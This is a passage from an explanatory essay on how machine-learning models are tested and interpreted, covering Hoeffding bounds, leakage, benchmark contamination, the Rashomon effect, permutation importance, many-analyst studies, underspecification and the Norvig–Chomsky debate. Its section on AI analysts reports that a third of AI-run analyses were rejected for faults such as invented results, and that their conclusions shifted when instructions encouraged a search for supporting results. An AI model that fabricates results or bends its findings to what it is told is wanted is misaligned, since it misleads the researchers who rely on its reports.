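Scores like these come with a guarantee that needs no theory of how the data arose. Let r be the model's true error rate, the share of mistakes it would make over an endless supply of cases, and r̂ the share it makes on n test cases. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives

$$P\left(|\hat r - r| \ge t\right) \le 2\exp(-2nt^2)$$

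Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for t gives

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

With n = 10,000, t is 0.0136, so in at least 95% of test sets of that size, the measured error lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The inequality allows for the worst case, a model that is wrong half the time. For a model with a 5% error rate, the usual bell-curve approximation gives a margin of about 0.4 points.

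The formula doesn't include the number of inputs or parameters, so 10,000 test cases measure the error rate of a forest with 1,000 inputs just as well as they measure that of a straight line. Goodness-of-fit tests, by contrast, lose power as the number of possible departures from the model grows.

The guarantee holds only if the test cases are independent draws from the distribution that will supply the future cases, and the model is fixed before anyone looks at the test cases. The first condition fails whenever that distribution changes after the test. It also fails, less obviously, when the test cases depend on one another. Hot days come in runs, for example, so Breiman's ozone test contained less information than the same number of independent cases would have.

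A large test set can also give an imprecise score if it contains few cases of the event being predicted. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) re-examined a model of civil war whose test data contained only 11 outbreaks. The model's reported score was 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95. Comparisons between models can also be imprecise: on the DNA data in the table, Hoeffding's margin for each error rate is 3.9 points, which is larger than the 2.3-point difference between the tree and the forest. Both models were tested on the same cases, so counting the cases that only one of them got wrong would be a more sensitive comparison, but Breiman gave only the two error rates.

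Even an exact error rate is an average, so two models with the same rate can fail on different people. The rate also depends on how common each outcome is. If 10% of the compounds sent to the chlorine tree contained chlorine, about a third of the compounds it flagged would contain none, despite 95% accuracy on both kinds. The error rate also does not show why a model works. A tree that had learned a quirk of how the laboratory recorded the spectra could have earned the same score.

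### Leakage

The test score is often wrong even when nothing in the world has changed. The usual cause is leakage, where the way researchers collected or prepared the data creates a link between inputs and outcome that won't exist in the cases they want to draw conclusions about.

Suppose a researcher has 5,000 yes–no measurements on each of 50 patients, and both the measurements and the diagnoses were decided by coin tosses. By luck, six or seven of the measurements will match the diagnosis in at least 36 patients. If the researcher picks one of these using all 50 patients and only then sets some aside as a test, the measurement will be right for about 73% of the test patients on average, but for only half of new patients. The test score is too high because the researcher used the test patients to choose the measurement.

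Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. Four of them break the separation between training and test data: having no test set, choosing variables using all the data (as in the coin-toss example), filling in missing values using all the data, and leaving duplicate records on both sides of the split.

With a fifth type, Hoeffding's guarantee still holds but the score is worthless. One study predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included whether the patient took drugs for it. Such a model does have a low error rate on similar records, but a doctor diagnosing a new patient does not have that input.

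In the other three types, the test set does not represent the cases the researchers care about. A model may be trained on records later than those it is tested on, or the same patients may appear in both the training and test sets. Breiman's ozone test avoided the first problem because the test years came after the training years. The test cases can also be poorly sampled, as in a study of autism diagnosis that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest.

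Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews, covering 17 fields, that together reported leakage in 294 papers. By May 2024, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a web page they maintain, listed 41 reviews in 30 fields and 648 affected papers. One review of work in law found problems in 156 of 171 papers. These counts cannot give an overall error rate, because the list contains only fields where somebody looked for errors. An error also doesn't prove that a paper's conclusion is false. AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* suggests that the count of about 650 papers is a vast underestimate, because medicine dominates the list and puts more effort than other fields into checking its own work.

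The civil war studies show how much leakage can matter. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers that predicted civil wars, tested on held-out data and shared their code. Four reported that complex models such as random forests clearly beat logistic regression, and all four contained leakage. One team filled in missing values for the training and test data together, and another used inputs that stood in for the outcome. After correction, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. All four papers appeared in leading political science journals, and readers could not have found the errors without the code.

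### Using one test set many times

An analyst can also spoil a clean test set by testing many models on it and reporting only the best score. Suppose 1,000 models guess at random on a test of 200 yes-no cases. The best will probably score about 61%, and if the analyst reports only that score, the model will seem to predict better than chance.

If the 1,000 models are fixed in advance, replacing ln 40 with ln 40,000 in the formula gives a margin that holds for all of them at once. With 10,000 test cases, the margin grows only from 1.4 points to 2.3. It grows much faster when each score influences the next model. If an analyst goes through 100 rounds and learns in each one only whether the latest model beat the best so far, the same reasoning has to cover every model that any sequence of answers could have led to. There are about 2¹⁰⁰ of these, which raises the margin to 6 points. This is the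 worst case, and ordinary tinkering may do far less harm, but the simple guarantee for models fixed in advance no longer applies.

Breiman himself tried other settings after seeing his forests' errors on the three larger data sets in the paper, and he reported this openly. On the ZIP codes, he followed what he called "an informed hunch" and offered the trees 25 inputs at each split. The test error fell from 6.3% to 5.8%, or about ten fewer mistakes on 2,007 digits, and he described the new results as the lowest that tree ensembles had achieved on these data. The improvement may be real, but he could have chosen the setting by out-of-bag error, as he did elsewhere in the paper, and kept the test digits for a final check.

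### Shared benchmarks as the engine

Donoho thought that Breiman had left out the main reason for the prediction culture's success, the *common task framework*. The term comes from the linguist Mark Liberman. Under this framework, organisers publish training data, competitors build prediction rules from it, and a referee scores the rules on test data that competitors cannot see.

Donoho also took the history from Liberman. In the 1960s John Pierce of Bell Labs judged that machine translation research had produced impressive theories, some derived from Chomsky's linguistics, but few translations that worked. His verdict ended most American funding for the field for decades. The field recovered after an IBM team made progress using Canadian government documents in both English and French. In the late 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, agreed to fund translation as a contest, with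 a government standards institute keeping the test data. The agency later ran similar contests in fingerprint recognition and many other fields. Liberman observed that error rates in such contests tend to fall by a steady percentage each year until they approach a floor, mostly through many small improvements.

Donoho argues that machine learning has succeeded in essentially the fields that have used the framework systematically. Everyone competes on the same measure, so organisers can settle disputes easily and a newcomer can beat an established theory. Breiman's own examples fit this account. Yali Amit and Donald Geman created one of the methods that inspired random forests. They developed it on handwritten digits from a 1992 competition, and it reached 0.7% error on 50,000 test digits, close to human performance. But the argument is historical, and contests are also easiest to hold in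 fields with plentiful data and a clear measure of success, so the framework may not be what caused their success.

The referee also protects against leakage as long as the test data stay secret, and Kapoor and Narayanan recommend the framework to scientists for this reason. They also warn that communities that adopt it can become fixated on a single accuracy figure.

### A worn-out benchmark

Language models learn from enormous collections of public text and code, so a test made from public material may already be in their training data. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for AI systems that write software, is a well-documented case. OpenAI published it in August 2024 with 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Three software developers had checked each problem. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a model receives the code and a description of the problem, changes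 the code, and succeeds if the changed code passes a set of automated tests.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark were responsible for the remaining failures. Its engineers examined 138 problems that o3, one of its older models, could not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

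These flaws would only lower scores, but OpenAI also found evidence of contamination, which raises them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests demanded a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly require. The model's written reasoning shows that it already had information about the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. All three could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some of the problems. Gemini could do this when given only a problem's identification number.

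The audit does not show how many points contamination had added to any model's score. It covered the hardest problems, so its 59.4% flaw rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 or so flawed problems are about 16% of the 500, so a model without contamination would be able to score at most around 84%. Scores near 81% therefore left little room for improvement without contamination. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of AI models, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

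OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and the best models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because the tests are so weak that incomplete solutions pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

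## Many models that fit equally well

A test score can show that a model predicts well, but models with very different forms may predict just as well. This is the first of Breiman's three lessons from machine learning. He called it the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses to a violent incident report the same facts in court but tell very different stories about what happened.

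### Three equations within one per cent

Suppose a dataset has 30 input variables and an analyst wants the best linear regression that uses five of them. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five. The analyst normally reports the choice with the smallest sum of squared residuals, but Breiman pointed out that many others usually come within 1% of it. He illustrated this with three five-variable equations. Only variable 8 appeared in more than one of them, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. Anyone who took the coefficients as facts about nature would draw different conclusions from each equation.

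Breiman saw the same effect in algorithmic models. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training cases, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on data with only three inputs, starting from different random weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

Breiman thought that having many models that fit equally well did the most damage to data modellers, because they interpret the fitted formula, while someone who only wants predictions can use any of them. Two statisticians can fit different formulas to the same data and find that both pass the standard checks. Because the checks only pass or fail each formula, they can't show which is better, and the two statisticians may draw different conclusions about the mechanism that produced the data.

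### The set of good models

Researchers now call the collection of near-best models a Rashomon set. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) defines it by an error tolerance, which in simplified notation is

$$R_\varepsilon = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} \;:\; L(f) \le L(f_0) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here 𝓕 is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is the error of model f on the data, f₀ is a reference model, usually the best in the class, and ε is the extra error the analyst will tolerate. The set depends on all of these choices. At one extreme, *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) allows any assignment of yes or no to N people, which gives 2^N models before the tolerance rules any out. A researcher who allows only short decision trees will get a far smaller set from the same data.

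A small invented example shows how much the models in one set can differ. Suppose that y = x₁ + noise and that a second input, x₂, has no effect at all. Both inputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.99, and the noise has a variance of 2. Consider the models that predict y by w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂, for different values of w. Their average squared error is

$$2 + (1-w)^2\,E\left[(x_1-x_2)^2\right] = 2 + 0.02\,(1-w)^2$$

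The true model has w = 1 and an error of 2. If the analyst accepts up to 1% more error, every w from 0 to 2 qualifies. These models include one that uses only x₂ and another in which x₂ has a coefficient of −1. Depending on which model they choose, the analyst could conclude that x₂ raises the outcome, lowers it or has no effect.

A careful data modeller would get some warning, because with 100 cases a regression on both inputs gives x₁ a standard error of about 1, as large as its true coefficient. But Breiman complained that analysts commonly delete the less important variables first. Once the analyst drops x₁ or x₂, the remaining input will have a small standard error, and the warning will disappear.

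### The hepatitis patients

Breiman's main example was a dataset on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables that he identified only by number. Peter Gregory of the Stanford Medical School had concluded that variables 6, 12, 14 and 19 were the important ones. In 1983 Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron repeated a similar selection on 500 resampled versions of the data, and none of the four variables was selected in more than 60% of the samples. Diaconis and Efron warned readers not to take Gregory's choice too seriously.

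Breiman fitted a logistic regression and a random forest to the same data. He averaged each model's error over 100 random test sets, as he had when comparing trees with forests.

| Model | Variables used | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Predict that everyone survives | none | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression | all 19 | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 7 and 11 | 22.9% |
| Logistic regression | 12 | 15.7% |
| Logistic regression | 17 | 19.3% |
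| Random forest | all 19 | 12.3% |
| Random forest | 12 or 17 alone | 14.3% |

In the full logistic regression, variables 7 and 11 had the largest coefficients relative to their standard errors, so they would usually be considered the most important. But a logistic regression on those two alone did worse than predicting that everyone survives. In the random forest, variables 12 and 17 were the most important. A forest using either one alone had most of the full forest's accuracy, and using both was no better. The two were highly correlated, so either could replace the other. Breiman thought this explained the 1983 result, because once a model fitted to resampled data included variable 12, adding 17 helped little, so neither could appear in most of the models.

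Breiman concluded that more accurate models give more reliable information about the mechanism, but the table supports a narrower claim. Logistic regression with variable 12 alone beat logistic regression with all 19, so much of the trouble came from estimating 20 coefficients from 155 patients, not from the logistic formula. The gap between 17.4% and 12.3% is only about eight patients. Breiman also seems to have picked variables 12 and 17 using all the patients before he tested them on held-out ones, which is a form of leakage. However, leakage would have lowered the measured error for variables 7 and 11 too, and they still did badly.

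Efron replied that variable 12 or 17 had appeared in 60% of the resampled analyses, and variable 19 alone in 59%. He asked in what sense any of the three variables was "important" or "not important". Breiman said the question had puzzled him on and off for quite a while, and that importance had no satisfactory theoretical definition.

### What shuffling a variable measures

Breiman's forest ranked the variables by permutation importance. To measure the importance of variable 12, the program shuffles its values among each tree's out-of-bag patients and leaves the other 18 variables unchanged. Each tree then classifies its out-of-bag patients using the shuffled data. The importance of variable 12 is the resulting increase in the forest's error.

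The method works on any predictive model, but the result describes that model and not necessarily nature. In the invented example, if the model uses only x₁, shuffling x₁ raises the error from 2 to 4 and shuffling x₂ changes nothing. If the model uses only x₂, the results are nearly reversed. If it gives both inputs equal weight, shuffling either one adds about 0.5 to the error. All three models are in the same Rashomon set. Bruce Hoadley, the credit-scoring researcher, made the same objection to Breiman, arguing that for any accurate model in which a variable matters, somebody can build an equally accurate one without it.

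Permutation importance also tends to be too high for correlated inputs, as Carolin Strobl and colleagues reported in 2008. In *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), Giles Hooker and Lucas Mentch traced this to the cases that shuffling creates. When two inputs are highly correlated, the real cases lie close to a diagonal line, but shuffling one input scatters the cases over the whole square. A forest has had no training data in most of that square, so it predicts badly there, and the added error raises the shuffled input's importance. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) repeats some examples of cases created by shuffling, including retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

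A larger test set does not solve the problem. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that in linear regression, a variable with no effect of its own can keep a positive importance however large the test set is, if it is correlated with a variable that does have an effect. The useless variable has some weight in the fitted model, so shuffling it increases the prediction error, and more test cases only make the estimate of that increase more precise.

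One solution is to shuffle only the part of a variable that the other inputs cannot predict, which keeps the altered cases realistic. The 2026 paper compares three new ways of limiting the shuffling and reports that they identify the variables that matter in the data-generating process far better than unrestricted shuffling.

Restricted shuffling also changes what the importance score measures. In the hepatitis data, variables 12 and 17 would both get low scores because each adds little once the other is known. Those scores would help a hospital decide whether it needs to measure both, but they would mislead a researcher looking for everything associated with death. Breiman saw it as a merit of his own measure that it found both variables. Neither measure shows whether changing a variable would prevent deaths.

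### Does accuracy require complexity?

Breiman's second lesson was that accuracy and simplicity conflict, which he called the Occam dilemma. He valued simple models. In the late 1970s he studied delays in Colorado's criminal courts and showed the judges a large decision tree, in which one split separated out District N, a slow district. On his way out he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." But trees predicted less accurately than forests, so he advised analysts to seek accuracy first and then try to understand the model.

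Hoadley disagreed from experience. At Fair, Isaac he had built a scorecard, which adds up points for a borrower's characteristics, from 36 candidate characteristics. Versions with 27 to 36 characteristics all performed equally well on the test sample. The 27-characteristic version slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had built on the same data. Only one of that scorecard's 162 point values was statistically significant, so a conventional analyst would have thrown most of them out. Breiman replied that the company's method was an exception.

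The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks it is the norm for many models to fit about equally well. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025), she argues that Breiman's first lesson undermines his second, because if a great many different models are nearly as good as the best one, some of them are probably simple. She had already made a version of this argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018).

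Rudin worked out the mathematical version with Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019). It treats models as points in a space, with similar models close together. If the near-best models fill a large enough region, that region contains whole neighbourhoods of complicated models. If every such neighbourhood also contains a simpler model that makes nearly the same predictions, then the near-best region must contain simple models too. This second assumption can fail if the simple class is too limited. For example, if the true relation is curved, there may be no straight line that comes close to it.

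When outcomes are noisy, complicated models generalise poorly, so analysts have to restrict themselves to simpler ones, and a larger share of those perform about equally well. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every patient's risk of dying is between 20% and 40% and depends on 50 variables in a complicated way. Even a model with every patient's exact risk would predict survival for everyone, so the rule "everyone survives" is as accurate as any model can be. This comparison depends on how error is measured, because the rule doesn't help a doctor who wants to know which patients have a 40% risk.

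Rudin limits her claim to noisy problems, where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. She accepts that enormous neural networks dominate for language and for images, where a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. In her own work on New York City's electricity grid, her team tried to predict manhole fires from dispatchers' notes and records going back to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines, two more flexible methods, did no better than logistic regression. The engineers could read the logistic regression, and their comments helped the team correct the data.

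She also thinks that Breiman compared forests with the wrong simple models. His trees came from CART, his 1984 algorithm, which picks one split at a time and never searches for the best tree as a whole. Computers can now find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), by Rudin and colleagues, presents a small tree that matches the accuracy of the black-box models on credit data released by FICO (formerly Fair, Isaac). The organisers of the competition that used these data had assumed that no such model existed.

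Breiman's own results partly support Rudin. His forest made far fewer errors than a single tree on letters, where the right answer is rarely in doubt, but hardly fewer on diabetes. On the hepatitis data, the error counts of a one-variable forest and the full forest differed by only about three patients. But the forest also did clearly better on types of glass, and his figures don't show whether a better small tree would have closed that gap. Rudin's theorem does not settle individual cases, so the analyst has to check each one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several very different algorithms. If they all perform about equally well, a simple model that does as well probably exists.

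Finding a simple model that predicts well does not show that it matches nature. Rudin's group built a second simple model of the FICO data, which uses a different kind of formula and is 72.3% accurate. Both models are easy to read, and the data give little reason to prefer either account of why people fail to repay. Rudin accepts this. She recommends learning about the data-generating process by measuring each variable's importance across many good models, fitted to many resampled datasets, and reporting the whole range.

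### One dataset, many analysts

Data modellers rarely see the range of models they could have chosen, because each team publishes one analysis. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) showed this range by giving 29 teams, with 61 analysts in all, the same data and asking them whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The data covered 146,028 pairings of 3,147 referees with 2,053 players from the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain. Two raters had coded the skin tone of the 1,586 players whose photographs were available.

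The teams had to decide, for example, whether to treat each red card as independent, how to allow for strict referees, and whether to adjust for a player's position or league. They used 21 different combinations of control variables. Their estimates of the odds ratio ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, which means that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Neither the analysts' expertise and prior beliefs nor other analysts' ratings of their methods readily explained the differences.

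Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, ran a larger study in which 161 researchers in 73 teams used the same cross-country survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The results ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. The organisers recorded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but more than 95% of the variation remained unexplained, according to a summary published by Germany's DeZIM Institute.

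Critics think that some of this disagreement comes from vague questions. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a later epidemiological study of the same type, reports that sociologists who re-examined the red-card study found that its teams had interpreted the question in four different ways. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the immigration study had tested several hypotheses, since its data contained six measures of policy support, from pensions to housing, and at least two of immigration. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that social scientists commonly have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it, and that the study had reproduced this situation. That is a fair defence, but it means that the spread of results reflects differences in what the teams were trying to measure as well as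 differences in modelling.

Unlike Breiman, the organisers did not select analyses with equal predictive accuracy, so the spread in these studies shows how far defensible models can disagree, not how far equally accurate ones can.

Since 2026 researchers have repeated such studies with AI systems as the analysts, which is cheap enough to do thousands of times. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets, including the red-card data. They specified in advance the exact quantity to estimate, removing much of the ambiguity critics had complained about. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results, but the results of the remaining 3,303 still varied widely. On American election surveys, the estimated effect of watching television news ranged from negative to positive.

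Bertran and colleagues also varied the analyst's instructions while keeping everything else the same. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when the instructions openly encouraged a search for supporting results than when they described the hypothesis as implausible. Instructions that just called the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

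In another experiment, *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 AI agents analysed the same New York Stock Exchange data, and for some hypotheses a single decision accounted for up to 95% of the variation in their results. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. Both can be true if the average share price rose. The agents' choices also depended on the underlying model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of those running on Anthropic's Sonnet used autocorrelation, while all of those running on its Opus used variance ratios. A hundred AI analyses may therefore agree because their underlying model tends to make the same choice.

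### One training procedure, many networks

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues studied the same problem in algorithmic modelling in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (preprint 2020, journal version 2022). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out accuracy. The analyst gets one of these models more or less by accident, and the models may behave very differently once deployed.

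Their simplest example is a data model, the standard equations for an epidemic, in which people are susceptible, infected or recovered. The parameter β is the rate at which infected people transmit the disease, and D is the number of days for which they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

The early data determine only the difference β − 1/D. For example, β = 1.2 with D = 1 and β = 0.25 with D = 20 both give growth of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early case counts equally well. But under the model's equations, the first pair implies that about 1.5% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 48%. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from these same equations, so the forecasts failed even though the model was exactly right. Epidemiologists deal with this by using outside evidence,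 such as how long patients remain infectious.

For the algorithmic culture, the group trained 50 ResNet-50s, a standard type of image-recognition network, on the same images with the same procedure. Only the random seed differed, which sets details such as the starting weights. The group tested all 50 on the usual ImageNet test images, on altered copies of those images, and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings.

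| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Reduced contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The low averages show that this type of network handles altered images badly. The last column shows the underspecification. The 50 networks were practically tied on ordinary images, but their scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. An engineer could not have used the ordinary test to pick the best network for pixelated images, because the correlation between the two scores was too weak to distinguish from zero. Even on ordinary images, two of the networks gave different answers for 16% of the images on average, despite their nearly identical accuracy.

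A larger network with far more training data was more accurate on every set of images, but it was underspecified too. The group adapted it to ImageNet 30 times, and the versions averaged 86.2% accuracy on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The standard deviation was 0.8 points on pixelated images, a third of ResNet-50's, but 1.9 points on images with reduced contrast, more than double ResNet-50's. These networks are old now, but the reasoning still applies. A training procedure that selects only for accuracy on ordinary cases does not favour models that also do well on others. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for every behaviour that a model will need.

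Later research has treated having many good models partly as an opportunity, because an analyst can choose among equally accurate models for another property, such as fairness or resistance to small changes in the input. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) cites evidence that some near-best small decision trees do as well on such criteria as trees built specifically for them. It also finds that a varied set of models is harder to attack, since an input designed to fool one model often fails to fool another. However, a collection of small trees can leak far more about the people in the training data than a single tree does.

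This kind of choice is easiest with small models. Rudin reports that computers can now list every good small decision tree for a dataset, so an analyst can compare them all. Nobody has such a list for large neural networks. The 50 networks in the ImageNet experiment were a small sample of what the same procedure could have produced.

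## Norvig's argument with Chomsky and the third position

In May 2011 Noam Chomsky sat on the opening panel of a symposium on brains, minds and machines held for MIT's 150th anniversary. Since the 1950s he had argued that knowing a language means having a system of rules in the mind, much of it inborn, that determines which strings of words are sentences. The psychologist Steven Pinker asked him about the success of probabilistic models learned from text. Chomsky said the work had some successes and a lot of failures. He also objected to its notion of success, which he thought was new in the history of science because it "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". According to *Technology Review*, he compared the researchers to scientists who could simulate a bee's dance statistically without trying to understand why the bee behaved that way.

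Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, replied in an essay, *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He took Chomsky to be making five claims: that engineering success with language is irrelevant to science, that accurately describing linguistic facts is just butterfly collecting, that statistical models are incomprehensible, that they simulate language by the wrong mechanism, and that they provably cannot learn a language, which must therefore be innate. Norvig drew a lot from a short remark, but Mark Liberman, who had studied under Chomsky, called the account "mostly accurate" in *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky* on Language Log.

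### Norvig's five answers

Norvig accepts that engineering success is not the goal of science, but he counts it as evidence, though not proof, that a model is at least partly right. He reported that by 2011 all the major search engines and speech recognisers used trained probabilistic models. In machine translation, statistical systems were the best for all of about 4,000 language pairs except Japanese–English, where a hybrid system tied. He had spent about 14 years trying to make logical rules work before he switched to probabilistic models, and he saw nobody switch in the other direction.

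Norvig replies to the charge of butterfly collecting that science needs both facts and theories, and that most of its history consists of laborious fact-gathering. To test this, he looked through the then-current issues of *Science* and *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes in science, and judged that every item was more about modelling the world accurately than providing insight. He admits that the judgement is ill-defined and that he may be biased. The test is weak, since his list includes papers on the origin of the mammalian brain and on the mutation behind dark peppered moths, which sound like explanations. *Foundations of Data Science*, a chapter of a 2022 textbook that Norvig co-wrote, gives a better example. Johannes Kepler fitted laws to Tycho Brahe's records of planetary positions. The laws predicted the planets' movements accurately, but nobody could say why they held until Newton derived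 them from gravitation in 1687. Kepler's work was a success by Norvig's standard, and it gave Newton something to explain.

Norvig agrees that nobody can understand a model by reading its billions of parameters, but he thinks researchers can still gain insight by studying where it succeeds and fails, and how its performance improves with more data. Breiman hoped to learn from random forests in much the same way. Both approaches share the difficulty that what researchers learn about a model may not be true of what it models, which in Norvig's case is the speaker.

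Most of the essay's linguistic argument concerns the charge that statistical models have the wrong mechanism. The models that Chomsky attacked in the 1950s were Markov chains, which choose each word based only on the few words before it. In "She never, ever, ever, ever fiddles around with electrical equipment," the verb must agree with "she", but after enough "evers" the chain has no record of the subject. Norvig concedes that a Markov chain therefore cannot handle all of English. Other probabilistic models can keep track of the subject, such as a probabilistic context-free grammar, which builds a sentence as a tree of phrases and gives each way of expanding a phrase a probability.

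Chomsky also argued that "the probability of a sentence" was a useless notion, since a sentence that nobody has ever said would have a probability of zero. Smoothing solves this problem by giving unseen combinations of words a small probability. In 1957 Chomsky had contrasted "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical, with the same words in reverse order, which are not. He said that no English speaker would have encountered either before. Fernando Pereira, later a colleague of Norvig's at Google, trained a model on newspaper text and found that it made the first sentence about 200,000 times more probable than the second. Norvig repeated the experiment with a cruder model trained on books published from 1800 to 1954, which predate Chomsky's sentence, and got a ratio of about 10,000.

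This result refutes the claim that statistics cannot distinguish the two sentences, but it does not make probability a measure of grammaticality. Norvig points out that both sentences are extremely improbable compared with "Effective green products sell well". He considers it an advantage of probabilistic models that they capture this difference, which a theory that only sorts sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical cannot do. It also means that a low probability can result from either bad grammar or odd subject matter, and the number alone doesn't show which.

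The claim that language is unlearnable rests on a 1967 theorem by E. M. Gold. Norvig describes it as a game in which one player picks a language from an infinite collection and reads out sentences from it. The other player must eventually sort new strings into sentences and non-sentences without mistakes. If the collection contains all the languages that context-free grammars can generate, no strategy guarantees success. Norvig answers that children don't face this task. He adds that in 1969 J. J. Horning proved that a learner can identify probabilistic context-free grammars to within an arbitrarily small error. Horning's proof only shows that such learning is possible in principle, because his procedure searches through grammars in a way that no child could. Norvig accepts that humans have some innate capacity for language, but he thinks nobody knows enough about it to say whether it is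 specific to language or to rule out statistical learning.

### Trained, probabilistic and mathematical models

Norvig thinks part of his disagreement with Chomsky comes from the word "statistical", and he replaces it with three terms. A mathematical model specifies a relation among variables, such as y = mx + b. A probabilistic model gives a probability distribution over the possible values of the variables. A trained model is one that an algorithm has selected from a collection of possible models using data, often by setting parameters such as m and b.

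A model can be trained without being probabilistic. Newton's law of gravitation is Norvig's example:

$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Newton's law of gravitation is deterministic, because it gives one exact force for any two masses and the distance between them. But it is also trained, since physicists had to estimate the constant G from experiments with random error. The ideal gas law is probabilistic in origin. Physicists can derive it from first principles by treating the positions of the molecules as uncertain. The law is false in detail, but it predicts well and gives more insight than a list of every molecule's movements would.

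Norvig believes that Chomsky objects to the kind of model that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed in 1948, but not to models like Newton's. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a Shannon model that predicts each word from the previous two needs a quadrillion (100,000³) probabilities as its parameters. If Norvig is right, Chomsky objects more to the number of parameters and their lack of meaning than to the use of data.

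Norvig uses English spelling to compare a short rule with counts from data. His figures come from a trillion words of text. Out of every 10,000 words, roughly this many contain the letters "ie" or "ei":

| | "ie" | "ei" |
|---|---|---|
| Directly after c | 14 | 5 |
| Elsewhere | 163 | 41 |

(The essay misprints the probability behind the 163 as ten times its correct value, but its sums are correct.) The rule "I before E" is right for 177 of these 223 words, an accuracy that Norvig gives as 0.793. Adding "except after C" changes the answer only for the 19 words in the top row. The longer rule gets the 5 words like "receive" right but the 14 like "science" and "society" wrong, so the accuracy falls to 0.753.

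Some teachers limit "i before e except after c" to words in which the letters sound like "ee". Norvig doesn't test this version, under which "science", "society" and "ancient" are no longer exceptions but "species" still is. Narrowing the rule this way is legitimate because a child can hear the sound before knowing the spelling, whereas limiting it to the words that happen to obey it would make it useless.

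Norvig says a model with the frequency of every four-letter sequence could be ten times more accurate than the rule, but it would give no concise insight into English spelling. Insight would require a model with information about sounds, syllables and the languages that words came from. Such a model could be trained or untrained, and probabilistic or not, so Norvig thinks a statistical model can provide insight.

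His other example has no uncertainty in it. When the US Supreme Court meets, every justice present shakes hands with every other. With n justices, each shakes n − 1 hands, and halving the total avoids counting each handshake twice:

$$h = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

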